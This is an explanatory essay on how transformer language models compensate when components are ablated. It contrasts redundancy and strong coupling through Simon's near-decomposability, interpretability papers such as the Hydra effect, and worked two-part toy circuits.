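# Redundancy or strong coupling: how to read compensation when parts of a language model are removed

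## What happens when part of a language model is removed, and what are the two readings?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns the steps for doing this during training, rather than having them programmed in. To find out what those steps are, researchers often disable one part of a trained model, leave the rest alone, and measure how much worse the predictions get. This procedure is called ablation, and it relies on the idea that if a part matters, the model should do worse without it.

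When researchers remove a part of a language model that clearly supports the right answer, the model often does only slightly worse, because later parts change what they contribute and make up some of the loss. This is compensation, which many papers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named one form of it after the monster that regrew its heads. Compensation by itself is consistent with two readings. The model may have several loosely connected parts that can do the same job, or its parts may depend on one another so closely that removing one changes what the others do and none can be understood alone.

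### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds in a small model and to tens of thousands in some large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites what it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that the vector at any depth is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. With normalisation left out, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the stream after layer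 $L$ as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the layers.

The formula has two kinds of layer. An attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. "Component" here means anything that adds its own output to the stream, whether a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron or direction within one.

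A component in a late layer reads a stream that already contains everything the earlier ones wrote, so influence runs only from earlier components to later ones. The architecture doesn't determine how strong that influence is. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream's dimensions. Depending on training, two heads can therefore use separate parts and never interact, or one can read exactly what the other wrote.

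At the end of the stack come two more steps. The final normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, $\sigma$, and a last matrix turns the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well. Up to a constant, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_t \cdot c_i,$$

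with $c_i$ the output of component $i$ and $w_t$ the direction in the stream that raises the score of $t$. So one can read off how much each component adds to the answer. There is a catch in $\sigma$, which depends on the whole stream. Take one component out and $\sigma$ changes, and every other contribution gets larger or smaller although the components behind them did nothing different.

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification and traces how GPT-2 small performs it. Its measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and was positive for 99.3% of them. A few late attention heads, called name mover heads, are most directly responsible.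 They attend to the earlier "Mary" and write it into the residual stream in the direction that raises its logit.

### Ways of removing a component

Experimenters "remove" a component by replacing its output with another vector, because later layers still need a vector from it. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, chosen at random or built to differ from the original in one respect.

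Replacing a component's output with zero has a known flaw. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Later components may rely on its average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found zero ablation noisy, so they used averages taken from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name belongs at that point but remove which name it is. Resampling keeps the replacement realistic but adds variance. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts because the effect differed a good deal from one to the next.

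The measured damage depends heavily on the choice of replacement vector. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two effects of a replacement vector. It deletes information the component carried, and it may also "spoof", feeding later layers false or incoherent information that does further damage. To keep spoofing low, they searched for the constant vector that hurts the model least. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median head or MLP layer, the damage under this optimal constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this accounting, most of what the standard methods measure as a component's importance is damage caused by the replacement.

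The error can also go in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model where only the final normalisation follows that head. On some tokens the correct logit went up, even though the head had been supporting it. Removing the head's vector made the stream shorter, which reduced $\sigma$, so the normalisation scaled up the contributions that remained.

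### Direct effect, total effect and compensation

To measure how much of a loss the network makes up, we need to know how large the loss would have been without compensation. This is the component's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit when every other component and the normalisation are held fixed. It equals the term $w_t \cdot c_i / \sigma$ in the sum above. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and later components can respond.

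McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. One would expect the reverse, because ablating a component removes its own push on the answer and also deprives later components of input they relied on. The total effect was smaller because something downstream was offsetting the loss.

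Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a formula:

$$\text{compensation} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. After ablation it contributes roughly nothing, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is −0.5, and if nothing else reacted the logit would fall by the same amount. In fact it falls by 0.2. Compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

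The same calculation works when parts of a model are damaged rather than removed. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by 0.54, so compensation was 1.16 logits.

The formula's result can be negative for a head that supported the answer, which means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. The result is also a net figure, since some later components raise their contributions after an ablation while others lower them. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in a final MLP layer shift slightly when a head is ablated, and that these shifts mostly cancel out. A small compensation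 therefore doesn't show that little changed.

Compensation is common but varies widely. In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, it restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. Rushing and Nanda found it for single heads across several model families, on ordinary text as well as on specially built prompts, but it varied so much from token to token that they doubted any one mechanism would explain it. Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits from the copying heads. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12.

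The Mary-and-John task is the best-known case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers changes a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. It attributes this to eight backup heads, whose contribution grows when the name movers are removed.

### Two readings of the same number

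The word "backup" suggests one interpretation, that the network contains more than one fairly self-contained component able to supply "Mary", and that another takes over when the usual one fails. McGrath and colleagues lean toward this reading when they describe layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because ablating one attention layer changed only a small number of later layers. Rushing and Nanda speculate about how such redundancy might work. In their account, an early component writes a signal into the stream that a task needs doing, and several later heads can do it. The first of them to read the signal performs the task and probably also writes that the task is done, which stops the others from responding. If that head is ablated, the signal remains in the stream and the next capable head responds to it. They also name heads that do not seem to fit this account, including those that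 copy from the immediately preceding token, which do not appear to be compensated for at all.

The rival reading starts from another of Rushing and Nanda's examples. An early component adds $x$ to the answer's logit, and a later one responds to it by subtracting $0.7x$, so the pair's net contribution is $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$, where the direct effect predicted $x$. The formula gives a compensation of $0.7x$, although no spare component took over. The two components were already coupled, and the measured compensation is the subtraction that stopped when the early one was ablated.

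*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) builds a general account on this idea. It argues that apparent repair is one component's fixed response to another, and that this response is already present in the intact model. It calls a component that opposes another's signal in this way a counterweight. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a related observation from ordinary runs without ablation, in which later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token.

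Both readings give the same numbers as the small example above, with a direct effect of 0.5, a fall in the logit of 0.2, and compensation of 0.3. In the first, head A contributes 0.5 and head B contributes nothing. When A is ablated, B contributes 0.3, so the logit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. In the second, A contributes 0.5 and B contributes −0.3 in response. When A is ablated, B contributes nothing, so the logit falls from 0.2 to zero.

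The two readings are not entirely opposed. A spare head that contributes little while the first head works, and more when it stops, must be sensitive to that head somehow, so this kind of redundancy involves some coupling. A model can also show both redundancy and coupling. McGrath and colleagues saw a later attention layer increase its contribution and MLP layers reduce their opposing effect after the same ablation. The dispute is over which description explains more of the compensation, and whether the dependence between components is slight enough to ignore when describing each of them.

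The choice between the two readings matters in practice because much of the work on explaining models proceeds part by part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states the aim as to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation", then say what each part does and test the description. This procedure suits systems that Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, whose subsystems interact only weakly with one another. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes the standard view that the components of such a system can, to some approximation, be studied separately and the results then combined. If compensation comes from loosely connected spares, the procedure still works, but the list of parts needs an entry for each backup. If it comes from close mutual dependence, the entries themselves are flawed.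 For example, "This head writes *Mary*" is a poor description of a head whose output a later component regularly cancels by more than half.

This doubt makes it hard to say which parts of a model matter. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that has a large direct effect, but whose ablation changes nothing, is irrelevant or is important and compensated for. McGrath and colleagues ask whether an answer should be attributed to the component that produces it in the intact model or to the ones that restore it after ablation. For the same reason, deleting the component behind an unwanted behaviour may not stop the behaviour. Barez and colleagues list compensation among the reasons why correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads, neurons and layers are the natural units of a network at all, because single heads and neurons tend to respond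 to several unrelated things. Even if heads are strongly coupled, then, it might be possible to divide the same network differently, into parts that depend only weakly on each other.

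## What did Herbert Simon mean by near-decomposability, and how would it apply to a transformer?

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found artificial intelligence research, looked for properties shared by complex systems such as firms, organisms and molecules. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that most complex systems are hierarchies, built from subsystems that have subsystems of their own. The parts of one subsystem usually interact much more strongly with each other than with parts elsewhere. For example, two employees in the same department deal with each other more than two in different departments do, and the forces inside a molecule are stronger than the forces between molecules.

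In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so small that a physicist can treat each molecule alone. Simon calls such a system decomposable. In a denser gas these forces matter but are still weak compared with those inside each molecule, so the system is nearly decomposable. According to Simon, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behaviour, not their internal details.

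### The building and its cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the temperature is nearly uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

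The rates of heat flow between cubicles form a matrix, with one entry for each pair. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. Simon formally defines near-decomposability as this pattern.

A small case shows where the two time scales come from. Take two rooms with two cubicles each, at temperatures $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$. Let the rate of exchange be 1 between cubicles of the same room and 0.01 between each cubicle and each cubicle of the other room. Then

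$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = (a_2 - a_1) + 0.01\,(b_1 - a_1) + 0.01\,(b_2 - a_1),$$

and the other three cubicles follow equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for $a_2$ from this one gives the difference within the room, and averaging over each room gives the difference between the rooms:

$$\frac{d(a_1 - a_2)}{dt} = -2.02\,(a_1 - a_2), \qquad \frac{d(\bar a - \bar b)}{dt} = -0.04\,(\bar a - \bar b).$$

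Temperature differences within a room decay about fifty times faster than differences between rooms. Suppose the two temperatures in the first room start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in the second at 20 and 0. After two units of time, the gap inside each room has shrunk from 20 degrees to about 0.35, while the gap between the room averages has only shrunk from 10 to 9.2. The gap between the averages takes about 101 units to shrink by the same proportion as the gaps inside the rooms.

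The second proposition holds here too, since the first room's average temperature changes at the rate $0.02\,(\bar b - \bar a)$, which depends on $b_1$ and $b_2$ only through their average. In Simon's building, only cubicles that share a wall exchange heat, so at first it matters which cubicle is next door, but once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough.

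The proof that this holds in general came a year before Simon's essay. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each of them. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, restate the result for a system that applies the same matrix $A$ at every step. They write

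$$A = A^* + \varepsilon C,$$

where $A^*$ contains only the blocks and $\varepsilon C$ the weak links between them. The behaviour of such a system depends on its eigenvectors, which are patterns that keep their shape from step to step, and its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which those patterns grow or shrink. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the patterns inside the blocks come as close as one likes to those of the system with the weak links cut.

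Shpak and colleagues point out that, early on, one can study each subsystem alone but can't yet summarise it in one number, because its parts haven't settled. Much later, one number is enough, but the subsystem no longer behaves as if it were alone. Being able to study a part in isolation therefore doesn't guarantee that one can summarise it briefly, or vice versa.

Holding one cubicle at a new temperature is the closest equivalent in the building to an ablation. If all four cubicles have settled and $a_1$ is then lowered by 10 degrees and held there, after two units of time its neighbour has cooled by about 8.5 degrees and the other room by about 0.3. Eventually every cubicle cools by the full 10. So near-decomposability slows the spread of a disturbance beyond its subsystem but doesn't prevent it. The neighbour cools along with $a_1$, whereas a compensating component would move in the opposite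 direction. Simon's criterion is based on the relative strengths of links, not their sign.

### Coupling, duplication and boundaries

Coupling and duplication are separate properties. Parts can be identical and hardly interact, like the molecules of a rare gas, or they can interact all day while doing different jobs, like colleagues in a department. Simon's criterion covers only the interaction, so it can't distinguish the two readings of compensation in a single pair of heads. In the earlier example, head B offsets 60% of the loss from removing head A, whether B is a spare that starts working or an opponent that stops.

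A spare head must be sensitive to the head it replaces, so the redundancy reading has to mean that the parts interact, but only through something narrow, such as a single signal that the task is done.

Simon uses the word "redundancy" in a different sense. He calls a structure redundant when we can infer part of it from the rest, and so describe it briefly. His example is a square array of 64 letters built from a few repeated blocks, which he describes with 35 symbols. A component that always subtracts 70% of what an earlier one adds is highly redundant in this sense, because we can infer its contribution from the other's, but it couldn't replace the earlier component.

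Near-decomposability also depends on where one draws the boundaries. In Simon's chemical example, covalent bonds have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the material divides into molecules. If $\varepsilon$ is below the strength of a hydrogen bond, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds count as a single subsystem. Simon concedes that where one stops dividing is "somewhat arbitrary".

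Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, quantify this with an uncoupling measure. For a division into two groups, it is the sum of the matrix entries that link one group to the other, divided by the sum of all the entries. In the four-cubicle building, leaving out each cubicle's entry for itself, the measure is 0.08 out of 4.08, or 2%, when the groups are the rooms. With the same heat flows, it rises to 99% if each cubicle is paired with one from the other room, and to 100% if every cubicle is treated as its own subsystem.

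Meyer and Wessell give no threshold below which a matrix counts as nearly uncoupled, and they note that finding the exact best division is feasible only for very small problems. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, adds that the matrices of real systems often don't show clear blocks. He proposes sorting the links by order of magnitude and looking for subsystems at each level separately. He says that deciding where one order of magnitude ends and the next begins is a judgment that draws on knowledge of the field.

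In a language model, near-decomposability allows a possibility between redundancy and strong coupling. A name mover head and its backups might be tightly coupled to each other and only weakly to everything else. We would then have to describe the group as a whole rather than head by head. The group also need not consist of whole heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) defines a form of modularity in which functionally independent parts appear only after such a rotation, and it tests candidate divisions by ablation. A network can therefore have separable parts even if its individual neurons look mixed.

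Simon expected natural systems to have separable parts because systems that evolve from stable intermediate forms should be more common. He imagines two watchmakers who are often interrupted while assembling watches of a thousand parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. The other has to start again whenever he puts down an unfinished watch, and by Simon's estimate he takes about four thousand times as long. The argument carries over poorly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't set finished subassemblies aside. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, it must be for some other reason. Simon also allowed that hierarchies may seem common partly because other kinds of complex systems escape our understanding. Similarly, the mechanisms that researchers manage to describe in language models may be the ones that happen to separate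 cleanly.

### From heat flow to a forward pass

A transformer processes its input in a single forward pass, from the first layer to the last. Each component runs once at each position, and nothing settles to an equilibrium. Applying Simon's idea to a transformer requires replacements for both his matrix and his time scales.

In a transformer, the obvious replacement for the rate of heat flow is how strongly a later component reads what an earlier one wrote. The 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small make more than 11,000 pairs in which one component could read another. In a matrix of these strengths, with components listed in the order they run, writers as rows and readers as columns, every entry on or below the diagonal is zero, because no component reads its own output or that of a later one. All the eigenvalues of such a matrix are zero. Ando and Simon's theorem gets its fast and slow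 rates from the eigenvalues, so it cannot separate fast from slow here.

The theorem's assumptions do not hold if one instead treats the residual stream as the system's changing state and each layer as one time step. The theorem assumes that the same linear rule applies at every step, while each layer of a transformer is non-linear and has its own weights. Shpak and colleagues note that the criteria for decomposability hold only for linear systems. The essay *Simon on complexity* argues more broadly that where causes combine non-linearly, it is doubtful that one can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems at all.

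The pattern of strong and weak links still applies to a transformer, with depth in the network taking the place of time. Simon's first proposition then becomes a prediction that ablating a component mainly disturbs its own subsystem over the next few layers. The second becomes a prediction that components much deeper in the network respond only to some summary of what that subsystem wrote. McGrath and colleagues make a claim of the first kind when they describe layers as loosely coupled, treating whole layers as the subsystems.

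The architecture already guarantees a weak form of the second prediction. A component reads only the sum in the residual stream, not its separate terms, so if two heads in the same layer swapped outputs, nothing later would change. But the sum in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers, while Simon's aggregate is one number per subsystem. Near-decomposability would require later components to respond to only a few directions in the subsystem's output, such as its total push toward "Mary".

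A transformer differs from the building in two ways that make it harder to judge whether it is nearly decomposable. First, even weak links eventually bring all the rooms in the building to the same temperature, but a forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers, which gives a weak link little time to have an effect. But a component may have a hundred weak links, and their combined effect could outweigh that of a strong one. Second, the building's walls stay the same, while the links in a transformer vary with the text because each attention head's weights depend on the input. A model might therefore be nearly decomposable on one kind of prompt and not on another.

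### Measuring how strongly components read each other

The simplest measure uses only the trained weights. The matrix $W_{OV}$ of an attention head turns what the head reads at one token into what it writes at another, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how strongly each token attends to each other one. Multiplying the matrices of an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ shows how much of the first one's output falls in directions that the second one reads. Elhage and colleagues turn this into a composition score,

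$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the second head reads none of the directions the first one writes to. Since unrelated matrices also overlap a little by chance, they subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

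This version covers the keys, which are matched against the current token's query. A second version transposes $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ and covers the queries. A third replaces $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ and covers the values, the information that the head moves from the tokens it attends to. An earlier head affects which tokens a later head attends to through the keys and queries, and what information it moves through the values.

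In a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads took part in no substantial composition. The exception was one first-layer head whose output fed the keys of several second-layer heads. The first-layer head records at each position which token came just before. A second-layer head can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Neither head could continue a repeated sequence alone, so the two are tightly coupled inside a model whose other heads mostly interact little, which is close to what Simon described. A software bug distorted the published plot of the composition scores, and a correction now accompanies it, so the exact pattern should be read with some caution. The model is also far simpler than any in practical use.

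A strong connection in a model's weights may not matter to its predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and output scores, which expanded its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to crowding, because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all the model's connections apart. They therefore also estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of the model's training loss), and removing 85%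 raised it by less than 0.1.

Simon's "empty world hypothesis" was that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. The pruning result gives it partial support. However, in a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved the predictions on average. Counting only connections whose benefit was statistically clear still leaves tens of millions of useful links in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would look sparser when described in other units. Sparse links also need not fall into blocks, since a few links per component are enough to connect a whole network.

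A second kind of measure uses what the components actually write on a given text. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compute interaction scores from an ordinary run, without ablating anything. For an earlier component $k$ and a later attention head at position $q$, the score is

$$\mathrm{std}_s\,\langle X_q, c_{ks}\rangle_{QK},$$

where $X_q$ is the residual stream at $q$, $c_{ks}$ is what $k$ wrote at position $s$, and the angle brackets stand for the later head's attention score between the two. The standard deviation runs over all the positions the head could attend to. A constant added to every position would leave its attention unchanged, so only the spread counts. For a later MLP layer, the score is the length of the vector that $k$'s output produces when it enters the layer's neurons.

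Chen and colleagues then compared these scores with how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed a component's output from later layers. For each component, they added up its scores with all later heads, and separately with all later MLP layers, over 1,000 sentences. Next they subtracted the component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted new text. They tested five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among components of the same layer, the rank correlation between score and damage (1 would be a perfect match in order) was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers.

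These correlations are high for a measure computed without altering the model. The test is easier than it may look, though, because Chen and colleagues picked five components per layer from across the range of scores, and a wide spread makes the order easier to get right. More importantly for Simon's question, each score is a component's total over all its readers. The result therefore supports the row sums of his matrix but doesn't show how each sum divides among the readers, which is where any blocks would appear.

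Their work on the Mary-and-John task comes closer to measuring single entries of the matrix. Wang and colleagues had found by intervention that certain heads, which suppress the repeated name, change where the name movers attend by changing their queries. Chen and colleagues traced credit backward from the name movers on 100 prompts, leaving out heads in the first layer. At least one of the suppressing heads appeared among the query-side sources every time, with a median rank of first, while such heads appeared among the key-side sources in 48% of cases, with a median rank of tenth. The method thus recovered the known link and its route through the queries. When no name in the prompt was repeated, the components that Wang and colleagues had identified appeared less often among the sources, by 30 to 70 percentage points in some layers. The circuit's strong links therefore vary with the task,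 as one would expect if the matrix depends on the text.

The first layer was an exception, because its heads received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the task was present. Chen and colleagues compare them to a constant background. Simon met a similar exception in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. He gave consumption a special role and still treated the rest of the economy as nearly decomposable. Anyone dividing a transformer into subsystems would probably have to treat its first layer the same way.

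Composition scores and interaction scores are both magnitudes, so a head that cancels "Mary" and a head that would copy "Mary" if the name movers failed could get the same score if they read the name movers' output equally strongly. Interaction scores also describe only the computation that took place, with the normalisation held fixed. Chen and colleagues state that a component can contribute a great deal to a result without being necessary for it.

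## Can the size of ablation effects tell redundancy from strong coupling?

You can't always distinguish redundancy from strong coupling by the size of ablation effects alone. Suppose removing either of two components does little damage, but removing both does a lot. A common argument for redundancy is that either component seems able to do the job without the other. But two components that don't affect each other can produce the same three effect sizes as two where one controls the other. Circuits small enough to calculate by hand show this most clearly.

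### Five circuits with two parts

Each circuit in the table has a first part $x$, a second part ($b$ or $n$) and an output $y$, which stands for the score of the right answer. In the intact circuit, $x = 1$. Ablation sets a part to zero, and the damage is how far $y$ falls.

The duplicates both output 1, and a downstream component passes on the larger value. The inhibited backup adds its output directly to $y$, but $x$ holds that output at zero. The counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever $x$ adds. The gate multiplies its two parts, so it needs both. Shared normalisation divides the sum of two parts by a length that also includes a third quantity $c$, with $b$ and $c$ both equal to 1.

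| Circuit | Rule | Damage: first part | Damage: second part | Damage: both | Both minus sum | Damage: first part, second frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | $y = \max(x, b)$, $b = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inhibited backup | $y = x + b$, $b = 1 - x$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | $y = x + n$, $n = -0.7x$ | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gate | $y = x \cdot b$, $b = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
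| Shared normalisation | $y = (x+b)/\sqrt{(x+b)^2 + c^2}$ | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.894 | 0.520 | 0.187 |

Each of the three ablations does the same damage in the duplicate circuit as in the inhibited-backup circuit. But the two duplicates aren't connected, whereas $x$ completely determines the inhibited backup. An experimenter therefore can't tell the circuits apart using only the three damages or any score calculated from them.

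Non-additivity, the "both minus sum" column, is easy to mistake for a sign that the parts combine in some non-linear way. The counterweight contains nothing but addition and multiplication by a constant, and it is non-additive too. To see why, split the damage from removing the first part into $d$, the loss of its own contribution, and $m$, the loss that comes from the change it causes in the second part. Let $s$ be the damage from removing the second part alone. When both are gone, it no longer matters what the first would have done to the second, so the damage is $d + s$. The difference from the sum of the single damages is

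$$(d + s) - (d + m) - s = -m.$$

For the counterweight, $m$ is −0.7, because removing $x$ also removes a subtraction, and the difference is 0.7. For the inhibited backup, $m$ is −1 and the difference is 1. If the second part instead passes on a supporting signal from the first, $m$ is positive and the joint damage is less than the sum.

So in a linear circuit, non-additivity measures the causal link between the parts. But the duplicates, the gate and shared normalisation produce non-additivity without any such link, because a later step combines the two parts non-linearly. A non-zero value in that column therefore doesn't show coupling in the sense of one component's activity changing with another's.

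### What separates a copy from a backup

The experimenter can tell the duplicates from the inhibited backup by measuring $b$ itself. Removing $x$ leaves $b$ at 1 if it is a duplicate, but raises it from 0 to 1 if it is the inhibited backup.

In a real network many components shift after an ablation, and most of the shifts may not matter. To test whether a particular shift matters, the experimenter ablates $x$ and freezes $b$ at its value in the intact circuit. The duplicates' output stays at 1, because $b$ was already at 1. The inhibited backup's output falls to 0, because the frozen $b$ can't rise. Gong and colleagues ran this test on attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the model's margin for the right name fell sharply.

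Freezing the second part doesn't distinguish an inhibited backup from a counterweight, because removing $x$ then lowers the output by 1 in either circuit. The backup contributes $1 - x$ and the counterweight contributes $-0.7x$. Both fall linearly as $x$ rises, and the important difference is the constant. In the intact circuit the backup contributes nothing and the counterweight contributes −0.7, so removing the backup alone has no effect, while removing the counterweight alone raises the output by 0.7.

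The test also puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, with $x$ absent but $b$ at the value it has when $x$ is present. In a language model, later components then receive an inconsistent residual stream. That inconsistency may cause some of the damage, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing.

Partial removal gives more information. If the experimenter scales $x$ down to 0.5, the inhibited backup rises to 0.5 and the duplicate stays at 1, but the output is 1 in both circuits. If the experimenter instead halves the output of both parts, the circuit with duplicates gives 0.5. The circuit with the inhibited backup gives 0.75, because $x$ supplies 0.5 and $b$ rises to 0.5 but is halved to 0.25.

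Even with gradual ablations, the size of the effects is not enough to tell redundancy from strong coupling. Suppose the duplicates instead follow the rule $y = x + b - xb$, a smoother way of combining two constant parts that are each sufficient. If the first part's output is multiplied by $s$ and the second's by $t$, this circuit gives $s + t - st$. The inhibited backup gives $s + t(1 - s)$, which is the same expression, so no full or partial removal of either part or both can tell the two circuits apart by their outputs. Freezing $b$ while removing the first part still can, because the copies then output 1 and the backup outputs 0. Partial removal is more useful for learning how $b$ responds, since its response might grow in proportion to the loss, as here, or begin only past some threshold.

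A component that doesn't change after an ablation is also hard to interpret. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, most later attention layers barely reacted. These later layers may not have used what the ablated layer wrote, or they may have used it but received it from the layer that compensated. McGrath and colleagues note that deciding between these explanations would take more detailed experiments with several ablations.

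### Why compensation in logits needs a response

The duplicates can't produce compensation as researchers measure it in language models, even though they look like the purest case of redundancy. This is because the answer's logit is a sum to which each component $i$ adds $w_t \cdot c_i / \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the scale set by the final normalisation.

Ablate component $k$ with a replacement that adds nothing to the answer's score, and write $c_i'$ and $\sigma'$ for the values afterwards. Since compensation leaves out the change in $k$'s own direct effect, it is the total change in everyone else's contribution:

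$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{i \neq k}\left(\frac{w_t \cdot c_i'}{\sigma'} - \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Only components after $k$ can change their outputs, so separating the change in outputs from the change in scale gives

$$\text{compensation} = \frac{1}{\sigma'}\sum_{i \text{ after } k} w_t \cdot (c_i' - c_i) \; + \left(\frac{1}{\sigma'} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\sum_{i \neq k} w_t \cdot c_i.$$

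If no later component changes its output and the scale stays the same, both terms are zero. Compensation measured in logits therefore always requires a causal link from the ablated component to something after it.

Suppose two heads both write "Mary" and neither depends on the other. Ablating one removes its full direct effect, because the other contributes the same amount as before. To compensate, the second head would have to contribute more when the first is removed, which would mean that it depends on the first.

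In the duplicates circuit, the component that computes the maximum writes to the answer. The part $x$ only feeds that component, so its direct effect is zero. Its total effect and compensation are also zero. The inhibited backup has a direct effect of 1, a total effect of 0 and compensation of 1. The counterweight's compensation is 0.7. Under shared normalisation, $x$ has a direct effect of 0.447 at the intact scale but a total effect of only 0.187. The difference of 0.260 is compensation, all of it from the change in scale.

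Passive duplication can still hide a part's importance, but only where something downstream saturates. A layer's non-linear function may already be near its ceiling when only one of two signals is present. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so if one component has already directed nearly all of the head's attention to "Mary", a second component that does the same has little effect.

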